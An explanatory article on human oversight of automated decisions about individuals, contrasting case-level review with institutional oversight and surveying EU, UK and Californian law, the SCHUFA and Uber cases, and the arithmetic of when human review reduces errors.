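# Human oversight of automated decisions: the single case and the institution

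## Deciding a case and setting the rules for cases

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people can check, change or stop what a computer system decides or recommends about individuals. Public agencies, banks, hospitals, courts and employers use such systems to grant benefits, approve credit, rank patients and sort job applicants, and they usually promise that a human stays in charge. This can mean that a person can examine the system's output about an individual and change the result, or that an organisation can decide whether to use the system, set the rules around it, check how it performs and switch it off.

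An invented benefits agency illustrates both deciding a case and setting the rules for cases. It receives 10,000 claims for housing support in a month. Its system compares each claim with tax and payroll records and scores it from 0 to 100, where a high score means that the claimant is probably not eligible. The agency pays every claim that scores below 70 without anyone reading it, and 9,000 claims do so this month. The other 1,000 go to two caseworkers with a recommendation to refuse. A caseworker reads the documents in the file and either accepts the recommendation or overrides it. Managers expect each caseworker to finish 25 claims a day, which leaves about 18 minutes for each. At the end of the month, an audit team re-examines 200 closed claims drawn at random from all 10,000.

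The caseworker exercises case-level oversight, in which a person examines one output about one individual and can change the outcome of that case. The managers and whoever supervises them exercise institutional oversight. They chose the system, the threshold of 70, the target of 25 and the size of the audit, and they can change any of these or withdraw the system. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes nearly the same distinction. It reserves the term "human oversight" for a person's judgment at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction, and separates this from institutional oversight, which Green wants to rely on most.

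### A test for each level

Case-level oversight requires that the reviewer could have decided the case differently because of facts in it. Formal authority to do so is not enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisers had formal authority to override it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser in such an office fails the test, whatever the regulations allowed. A caseworker who overrides every tenth claim to look diligent also fails, because the facts of the case are not her reason for overriding. A count of overrides is therefore not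 sufficient evidence of oversight, and a reviewer who agrees with the system all week can still pass if she would have disagreed had the documents been different.

Institutional oversight depends on whether the institution can both detect a faulty rule and change or stop it. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

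Either kind of oversight can work without the other. Suppose the benefits agency's scoring rule counts a one-off payment of back wages as regular monthly income, and 100 claimants received such a payment. All 100 score above 70. A caseworker reads one claimant's payslips, recognises the lump sum and approves the claim, so case-level oversight has worked. But if nobody collects the reasons for overrides, the rule will wrongly score another hundred people next month, and the outcome of each claim will depend on which caseworker opens the file and how closely she reads it.

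In the reverse arrangement, the caseworkers may only confirm that the documents are complete, while the audit team finds two refused back-pay claims in its sample, traces the refusals to the scoring rule and has the managers correct it within six weeks. The institution passes its test, but no one who handled the refused claims could have decided them differently, and those claimants get their money only if the agency reopens old files.

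The audit is also bad at finding rare faults. A random sample of 200 from 10,000 claims covers 2% of them, so the team can expect to see two of the 100 back-pay cases, and there is about a 13% chance that it sees none (0.98 to the power of 100). If the fault affects only ten claimants, the chance of missing all of them rises to about 82%. An audit of this size works tolerably for common faults, but a caseworker with the file open may be the only person likely to notice a rare one. However, she will never see an error among the 9,000 claims that the agency pays automatically, such as a payment that is too low.

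The two levels are logically separate, but in practice the institution sets the conditions under which the caseworker works. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax office income data with what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and could in theory override them. The EDPS reports that many staff processed the notices without proper review, under internal targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. When an institution sets a target of 25 claims a day, it also decides how much oversight there will be of individual cases.

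### From the caseworker to the system designer

Research on case-level power in public agencies predates automated decision software. Lipsky (1969), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, defined a "street-level bureaucrat" as a public employee who deals constantly with citizens, has considerable independence on the job and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. Lipsky's examples were police officers, teachers and lower court judges. They had too little time and information, so they took shortcuts. An officer breaking up a bar fight might arrest both men because there was no time to find out who started it. Judges with tens of thousands of cases a year decided on bail and sentences without knowing the defendant's background. People also made contradictory demands of these officials, expecting them to treat everyone alike and to judge each case on its merits.

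Lipsky went on to argue in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* that the decisions of overburdened workers add up to policy, whatever the legislature intended. If a benefit rule covers "reasonable housing costs", for example, in practice it covers whatever caseworkers accept as reasonable. Discretion, the authority to choose among outcomes in view of the facts of the case, therefore allowed workers to do justice to individuals but also led to unequal treatment. Case-level oversight carries the same risk, because a reviewer who can respond to a claimant's circumstances can also act on prejudice.

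*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes what happened to this discretion when large agencies computerised. Its main case is the Dutch student grant, where officials once decided almost everything. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education. The agency began using computers in the 1960s, at first to store records and print letters, but automating each step required it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials were still legally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms, the computer decided, and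 a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver go with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Then the government moved the offence from criminal to administrative law and built an information system to handle it. A camera now recorded the number plate, and a central agency sent a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. A missing sign no longer reduced the fine, because the law made no allowance for it.

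Bovens and Zouridis call an agency a "screen-level bureaucracy" when officials still handle cases but work through templates and decision trees, and a "system-level bureaucracy" when routine cases are processed without an official. In the second kind of agency, discretion moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who decide how to define a vague term or which databases to connect. When designers translated the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, an administrative court rejected their interpretation. A designer's interpretation of a clause applies to every applicant at once, rather than only to the cases one caseworker handles.

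They saw gains in the change as well as losses. An expert system cannot look out of the window to see who came by car. But they worried about a new kind of arbitrariness, caused by rigidity rather than bias. They proposed remedies for both the rules and the individual case: parliamentary review of the software, public access to decision trees, hardship clauses, and a guarantee that a staff member will assess a person's situation on request. They accepted, however, that a full account of why the law is just was "no longer feasible in each concrete case". They limited the argument to large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed law, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

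Eighteen years later, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reported that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens filed each year. Officials handled the remaining cases, which the software selected. The paper also described studies suggesting that the transfer of discretion away from frontline staff was less complete than it appeared. Inspectors behaved strategically to protect their room for judgment, and one study of Dutch agencies found that frontline discretion had become hidden instead of moving elsewhere. Staff can still influence a result through the way they enter the facts.

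They found that the software in both the tax and child benefit systems had grown by additions over many years, and even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the administrative process around them. An institution with such software will struggle to find a faulty rule, even if it has the authority to change it. Correcting a single case was also difficult. Other agencies reuse the tax authority's income figure, and some systems could not delete a withdrawn decision, so staff could only attach a note that it was wrong. A reviewer might therefore correct a decision while its effects continued in another agency's system.

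### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and lawyers commonly describe human involvement by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces an output. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the law firm publication *In Principle*, sets out the three models that the European Commission's expert group on AI adopted in 2019. With a human in the loop, the process cannot finish without a person's active involvement. A human on the loop monitors a process that can run by itself. A human in command exercises general control and decides when and how to use the system. In the article's example of software that sets pay rises, a human in command checks that the overall results respect some standard of parity but does not review individual rises. "Human over the loop" has no settled meaning. Some writers use it for a supervisor who can take over, others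 for something closer to command.

Even the best known of these terms, "human in the loop", is used in different senses. A handbook page titled *Human Agency and Oversight* describes the human in the loop as able to intervene in every decision, which is a weaker condition than being a required step in each one. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to distinguish the terms by what happens if the person does nothing. A human is in the loop, or "constitutive", if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop, or "corrective", if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them, or alter the process itself. They compare the constitutive human to a gate and the corrective human to a switch.

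The benefits agency could design its caseworker's screen so that refusal letters go out only after she approves them, or so that they go out after 48 hours unless she stops them. She has the same documents and authority either way. But if she is ill for a week, claimants wait under the first design, while under the second the agency sends out refusals she hasn't reviewed.

Baum and Laux further divide corrective involvement by its timing. Synchronous intervention comes before the individual decision takes effect. Asynchronous intervention comes afterwards and changes how the system treats later cases. Anticipatory intervention sets limits in advance, and it counts as oversight of any kind only if people return to those limits in the light of how the system behaves; otherwise it is ordinary design. Applied to the agency, the scheme looks like this:

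| Person | Position | Can change this claim? | Can change later claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker who must approve each refusal | In the loop | Yes | Only by persuading managers |
| Caseworker who can stop a refusal within 48 hours | On the loop, synchronous | Yes | Only by persuading managers |
| Auditor of closed claims | On the loop, asynchronous | Only if the agency reopens it | Yes, if managers act on the findings |
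| Manager who sets and revises the threshold | On the loop, anticipatory | No | Yes |

Some people in the corrective group can still affect the individual decision, while others can affect only the process. The division between case-level and institutional oversight therefore falls within that group and does not match the division between "in" and "on".

Holding a position in the table does not guarantee oversight. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared for the role who can consciously monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A caseworker who rubber-stamps decisions, clicking "approve" on everything without assessing it, is in the loop but oversees nothing. They also argue that oversight is always corrective, so even a conscientious caseworker at the gate is part of the process and oversees it only to the extent that she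 also watches it from outside. This is stricter than common usage, and Green would certainly count her as an overseer. But someone absorbed in finishing 25 claims is indeed badly placed to notice that the system is wrong about a whole class of them. Still, it matters to the claimant that somebody can say yes, and case-level oversight includes that person whether she is at a gate or beside a switch.

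### "Meaningful" and "effective"

Most writers agree that oversight must be more than a formality, but they disagree about what else it requires. In the broadest sense, oversight is meaningful if it can change outcomes for reasons. Data protection law has its own requirements, but the EDPS says that its paper offers no legal interpretation. The paper separately defines two words that others often use interchangeably. "Meaningful" oversight is "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions" rather than a symbolic gesture, and the human involved must have the power and position to monitor the system in substance. "Effective" oversight has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes" by preventing or mitigating harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable.

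Meaningfulness mainly concerns the reviewer's role, while effectiveness mainly concerns what happens to people as a result. An inspector could learn a good deal about meaningfulness in an afternoon at the agency by asking how much time caseworkers have, what they can see and whether anyone punishes overrides. Assessing effectiveness requires outcome data and an estimate of what would have happened without the caseworkers. The two definitions overlap, however, because the EDPS includes better decisions in both. A caseworker with ample time and authority who overrides the system mostly when it is right would fail both definitions, but she would pass the case-level test given earlier, which asks only whether she could decide otherwise on the facts. This narrower test is useful because it can establish whether a reviewer has real power before anyone argues about whether she uses it well.

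Both EDPS definitions also lean towards the single case. The paper concentrates on real-time oversight, arguing that this is the last point at which a person can step in before an output takes effect. It treats audits and public approval before deployment as necessary complements.

### What people want from oversight

Four aims recur in the literature, and the two levels serve them unequally.

- **Fewer errors.** Audits and rule changes can remove a common fault from thousands of claims at once. A caseworker can catch the odd one, if it reaches her desk.
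- **Attention to individual circumstances.** This is chiefly case-level work. Green describes it as a basic commitment of street-level agencies, one that fixed decision rules cannot honour when a situation is new or unusual. Institutions can help by writing hardship clauses, but somebody still has to judge whether a claimant's hardship qualifies.
- **An answerable person.** A caseworker can explain why she refused a claim. She cannot explain why the threshold is 70, and the EDPS warns against making the person at the controls a scapegoat for failures in design, training or procedure. Only managers, and in a public agency the minister above them, can answer for the rule.
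- **A way to contest.** A claimant needs someone with authority to reopen her file, which is a case-level power. She may also need to see the rule that produced the refusal, and only the institution can publish it. If she wins her appeal over the back pay, she gets her money. The other 99 claimants get theirs only if the agency treats her appeal as evidence about the rule.

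## What the law asks of the human in a single decision

In the European Union, a decision about a person can be unlawful because no human took part in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

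An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin.

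Human involvement can therefore matter before or after a decision. If the caseworker at the benefits agency really decides whether to refuse a claim, the refusal is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If she doesn't, the agency needs a law that authorises automated refusals, and the claimant may have to ask for a human to review the refusal. Many organisations would rather avoid Article 22, and the easy way to try is to have an employee click "approve".

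In joint guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators say that human intervention must be more than symbolic, and that the person who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Metikoš (2023) summarises this position in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on court rulings about ride-hailing companies. Under the guidelines, the person who intervenes should also consider all the relevant data. When organisations assess the risks of the processing, they should record how far and at what stage a human is involved.

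An inspector can check a reviewer's authority and competence from a job description and a training record. It is harder to establish whether the reviewer's involvement was more than symbolic, because that depends on what the reviewer did with a particular file.

### When a score counts as the decision

The regulators' rule fits an organisation that both produces a recommendation and reviews it. In consumer credit, one company often calculates the score and another decides on the loan. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, estimates how likely consumers are to repay by comparing them with people who share their characteristics, and sends the results to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her.

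OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

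The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court worked through the conditions of Article 22 one at a time:

- **Is there a decision?** The GDPR does not define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- **Is it based solely on automated processing?** SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and the Court considered the condition met.
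- **Does it affect the person significantly?** The German court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. That was enough.

The Court applied the word "solely" to the calculation of SCHUFA's score, in which no loan officer takes part. The work of the bank's loan officer becomes relevant only when the Court asks how much the score affects the applicant. The more closely her refusals follow the score, the stronger the case that the score was the decision. A bank therefore cannot take the score outside Article 22 merely by having someone sign the refusal letter.

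The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. People subject to a solely automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, and the bank generally could not provide it because it did not have it. The CJEU added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether the national law on scoring provided one. The German court had doubted that it did, since the law regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

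The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong, and a refusal rate is an imperfect measure of reliance. Two banks might each refuse 97 of 100 applicants with insufficient scores. At one, the loan officer reads only the score and makes three exceptions for existing customers. At the other, the officer reads every applicant's payslips and finds good reason to lend to three of them. The refusal rates are the same, but only the second officer could have decided each case differently because of its facts. The CJEU did not have to distinguish between such banks because the question referred to it already assumed that the lender relied strongly on the score.

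It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies when a single organisation both calculates the score and decides the claim. The benefits agency does both, so a claimant can ask it about the score and the refusal, and the gap that concerned the Court does not arise. But the broad definition of a decision would still cover the score. If the two caseworkers refuse nearly every claim that scores above 70, a claimant could plausibly argue that the agency made the decision when it calculated the score.

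### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, which governed automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

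Whether the human reviewer was a formality now matters less in the UK than in the EU. The new law still restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, and it prohibits solely automated decisions where the organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance. Otherwise, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides four safeguards. It must inform the person about the decision, let them make representations, let them obtain human intervention and let them contest the result. For most decisions, then, finding that the reviewer was a formality means that the organisation owed the person these safeguards, but it does not make the automation itself unlawful.

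Under Article 22D, a minister can also make regulations, which Parliament must approve, stating that particular kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. The government could use this power to stop employers from presenting a quick click as review, or to declare fairly minimal review sufficient.

The Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. One of their decisions is "entirely" automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence it. The caseworker who has 48 hours to stop a refusal has such an opportunity even if she never opens the file. The Act applies the ordinary "meaningful" standard to the police and other law enforcement bodies. They can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful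 human involvement.

The Act does not say what makes involvement meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposed an answer in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) that it updated on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) contains five criteria for the person involved, who should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
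- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- consider the relevant data and the factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO expects reviewers to apply it every time they make a decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing or building the system does not count as human involvement, because designers finish long before anyone's case arises and cannot alter a specific outcome. Neither does entering the data it processes. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human was involved.

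Under this reading, neither the managers' choice of threshold nor the audit team's monthly re-examination of 200 closed claims would make any single decision at the benefits agency less automated. The 9,000 claims that the agency pays without anyone reading them would be solely automated decisions. The ICO treats approving a benefit as having a legal effect, just as refusing one does, so the agency would owe all 9,000 claimants the four safeguards even though it approved their claims. The safeguards could matter to a claimant whom the agency has paid too little.

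The ICO accepts that a system makes no decision of its own when it merely applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. It contrasts this with a lettings platform that judges applicants from their letting history, ratings and payment behaviour. The agency's score evaluates people in much the same way before anyone applies the threshold. This weakens any argument by the managers that a human made these decisions by setting the threshold at 70.

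When a refusal goes out after 48 hours unless the caseworker stops it, the decision has meaningful human involvement under the draft only if she reviews the case within that time. The agency could not rely only on her having the power to stop it.

The criteria are less demanding about what the reviewer must look at. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful involvement. But the final criterion covers only the data and factors on which the decision was based. A manager who reads only the clocking-in record can confirm the times without learning that the employee had permission to start late.

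The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*, and the guidance was still a draft in June. The ICO plans to publish a revised impact assessment with the final version. Until then, the five criteria indicate how the regulator reads the Act, but only the statutory wording binds organisations.

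The ICO's draft assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), states that 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, although the share among large businesses was 10%. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or analytics, and infers from the low figure that many of these systems retain some human involvement. In a government survey of businesses that use AI, 84% said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking.

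These are organisations' own descriptions, and a business that inspects one output in fifty can truthfully say that it checks outputs. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO concluded many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. A sample of 30 cannot establish how common the mistake is, but it suggests that an organisation's own label for its system is poor evidence of what its staff do.

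### Two Uber cases

Uber has faced two major European cases over deactivating drivers' accounts. In the first, Uber said employees had reviewed the decisions, but a court did not believe the review was substantial. In the second, a regulator found that nobody had reviewed the decisions.

In the earlier case, Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and permanently removed them from its platform. Uber said that software applying dozens of rules had flagged suspicious activity, and that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as real human involvement (van Helden, 2021, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*).

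The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion on 4 April 2023. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court held that Uber had based its decisions about three of the drivers solely on automated processing and had infringed Article 22. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which made it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened.

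Summaries of the ruling disagree about whether the human involvement was meaningful. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports the court's criticism that Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Yet the same page also reports that the court found meaningful human intervention in all the cases, which resembles the district court's view from 2021. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, supports BDK Advokati's account that the court rejected Uber's reliance on a human in the loop because, on the facts, the reviews were only symbolic.

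Uber's arrangement looked respectable on paper. Two people examined each case, they had the authority to decide, and a protocol required them to look beyond the software. But Uber lacked proof that any of this had affected the three decisions. Uber had to provide that proof because a dismissed driver cannot know what the reviewers in Kraków did.

The interview helped because it gave the reviewer information that didn't come from the software. But it is only indirect evidence of a meaningful review, because a reviewer can hold an interview after making up her mind, and another might clear a driver by studying trip records without phoning him. A note of what the reviewer examined and why she agreed with the software would be better evidence, which is a practical reason for the ICO's advice to keep a record.

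The finding also determined what the drivers could learn, because the Court of Appeal decided that people have a right to information about an algorithm's logic only when the decision is solely automated. As Metikoš explains, Uber therefore had to tell the drivers subject to such decisions which factors it had considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. But the court rejected the request of the driver Uber had interviewed, which means that a driver who receives a genuine human review can lose the right to find out why the software flagged him as suspicious.

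Metikoš objects that an algorithm may play a crucial part even where a human makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted such a request about a decision that was not fully automated. The objection has force for anyone contesting a result, because a driver whose location data was misread by the software needs to know that it used that data, even if a human made the final decision. Uber was slow to provide even what the court had ordered. Eurofound records that in October 2023 the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

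The later case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, filed a complaint on behalf of 171 drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, passed it to the Dutch data protection authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national regulators cooperate. Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, and removed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about this, and noted that the violations had stopped.

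The reason for the finding was simpler than in 2023. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Uber has appealed, and no court has yet issued a final ruling. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Uber says 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

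The two cases differ in what they show about rubber-stamping. The fine is among the largest imposed under the GDPR, but the regulator imposed it for decisions it believed no one had reviewed. It is therefore a poor guide to how a regulator would treat an employer whose staff open every file and approve it after ten seconds. The 2023 ruling is closer to that situation, and it depended on Uber's failure to prove its account of three decisions.

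### The organisation around the reviewer

The Dutch authority also addressed hasty reviews in its July 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention. The guidance groups the conditions for such intervention under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The quality of a single review therefore depends partly on how the organisation has arranged the work.

At the benefits agency, an inspector using these headings could begin by asking the caseworkers whether they understand what a score of 82 means and feel free to reject it. She would check whether their screen shows the payslips beside the recommendation or behind three menus. Under process, she would consider the target of 25 claims a day. Under governance, she would ask which manager is responsible for the quality of the reviews, and whether that manager would notice if a caseworker had approved 500 recommendations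 in a row.

An inspector can examine all this, including causes beyond the reviewer's control, before anyone is harmed. An inspector who assessed each employee's authority and training could easily have missed the internal targets behind Australia's Robodebt notices.

An organisation's arrangements cannot prove whether someone reviewed a particular decision. A caseworker with a well-designed screen and plenty of time may still approve a refusal without reading the file, while a caseworker in a badly run office may spend an hour on one claimant's bank statements. Uber's two-person review and written protocol would have done well in an assessment of its process, but they did not persuade the Court of Appeal. Evidence about the organisation helps show how likely it is that a decision received proper attention, but a dispute about one person's case still needs evidence from that case.

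### California's definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency similarly uses human involvement to determine which technology its regulations on automated decision-making cover. The regulations concern significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and the agency defines substantial replacement as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

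To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision. She must review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision. She must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The California definition requires the reviewer to consider more information than the ICO's draft does. The HR manager with the clocking-in record would also have to consider the note in the employee's file that allows a late start, because it is relevant to the warning. The requirement to act on one's own analysis is also useful, because a reviewer who may change a decision only when the software reports low confidence has some authority, but what she finds in the file does not entitle her to use it.

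California requires less expertise, because the reviewer must know how to interpret a score but need not understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. A caseworker might correctly read 82 as "probably not eligible" but not know that the system often misclassifies lump-sum payments, and so not check the payslips. The definition also doesn't require a record of each review, so a business accused of rubber-stamping could, like Uber, have a plausible procedure but little evidence that anyone followed it.

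### An official's duty to inquire

Much of the protection in data protection law applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. English administrative law offers another way to challenge decisions by public bodies, whether or not a human was meaningfully involved. It comes from a 1976 dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council, near Manchester, over plans to reorganise the local schools. In the House of Lords, then the highest court, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to obtain the information he needed to answer it. Lawyers call this the *Tameside* duty.

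The duty to make reasonable inquiries can be argued to apply to AI advice. An official who must decide whether a claimant is eligible for housing support has to inform herself about that claimant. A score of 82 from an AI system is some evidence, but it doesn't show which payments the system counted or whether they were regular. If the score depends on income and the payslips are in the file, a reasonable official would look at them before refusing. On this view, an official who adopts a recommendation without any inquiry acts unlawfully, even if she had the training and authority to reject it. The same reasoning applies to an official who asks a chatbot to summarise a long application and reads only the summary. An organisation's list of decision systems may not include this use of a chatbot.

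The duty leaves the public body to decide how much inquiry a case needs, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiry made. An agency with 1,000 proposed refusals a month can argue that 18 minutes per case and a well-tested system are reasonable. Error rates from its audits could support that argument, so evidence about the whole system might justify a lighter check of each case. The argument becomes much weaker once the agency knows of a fault. After a caseworker has reported that the system misreads back pay, it is hard to see how a colleague could reasonably refuse the next such claim without checking. The duty binds only public bodies, so it does not protect Uber's drivers or people refused a loan by a private lender.

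The table compares what these tests require of the person who makes or reviews a decision. "Independence" here means that the reviewer forms her own view before accepting the output.

| Requirement | EU regulators' guidelines | ICO draft (UK) | California privacy regulations | *Tameside* duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Has discretion and authority to alter it | Can make or change the decision | Assumed, since the official holds the power to decide |
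| Information | All relevant data | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | Whatever reasonable steps would uncover |
| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Understands logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Can interpret and use the output | No separate standard |
| Timing | Organisation identifies the stage of involvement | Before the decision is applied, in every case | No separate rule in the definition | Before the official decides |
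| Independence | More than a token gesture | Active review with real influence | Decides on the basis of her own analysis | Must address the right question herself |
| Record | Degree and stage of involvement, in the risk assessment | How the human was involved in the decision | None in the definition | No separate rule, though a record helps to prove inquiry |

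## How a person checks one output, and when the check fails

A reviewer can satisfy every legal test and still make decisions worse if she cannot tell the system's wrong outputs from its right ones. Researchers have studied this most closely in medicine, where they can often establish the correct answer.

### Errors corrected and errors added

Suppose that the benefits agency has fixed its fault over back pay, and that of the 1,000 refusals its system recommends each month, 50 (5%) are still wrong and 950 are right. The caseworkers catch 40% of the wrong ones, which removes 20 errors. If they also overturn 3% of the right ones, they add 28.5 errors on average, and the agency ends the month with 58.5 errors, more than the 50 it would have had without their check. If they overturn only 1% of the right ones, they add 9.5 errors on average and the total falls to 39.5.

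In general, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right outputs that they spoil. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the share of errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the share they introduce. Review lowers the error rate only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, that is, if reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil. For yes-or-no decisions, more than half of their overrides must be right. In the example, review stops lowering the error rate when the caseworkers spoil about 2.1% of the right recommendations.

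A more accurate system is harder to improve. If 1% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, caseworkers who catch 40% of the errors correct four, and they do more harm than good if they wrongly override more than 0.4% of the other 990. If 20% are wrong, they correct 80 and do more harm than good only if they wrongly override more than 10% of the correct ones. A caseworker who improves the results of a poor system can therefore worsen those of a good one without changing how she works. She may also look more diligent when she does harm. In the original example, the caseworkers override 4.85% of recommendations in the month when they make things worse and 2.95% in the month when they help.

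The formula counts all errors as equally bad, but an agency might not. If a caseworker overturns a correct refusal, the agency pays someone who is not eligible, whereas a claimant may lose her home if the caseworker lets a wrongful refusal stand. If the agency counts a wrongful refusal as twice as bad as a wrongful payment, even the caseworkers who turn 3% of the correct recommendations into errors reduce the weighted total, from 100 to 88.5. An agency therefore has to decide how much each kind of error matters before it can say whether its reviewers help.

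### One claim, from score to record

The values of *c* and *f* depend on what a reviewer does with each file. A full review of a claim that scores 82, with a recommendation to refuse, has six steps. The caseworker sees the output, gathers other evidence, forms a view, compares it with the output, decides, and records what she did.

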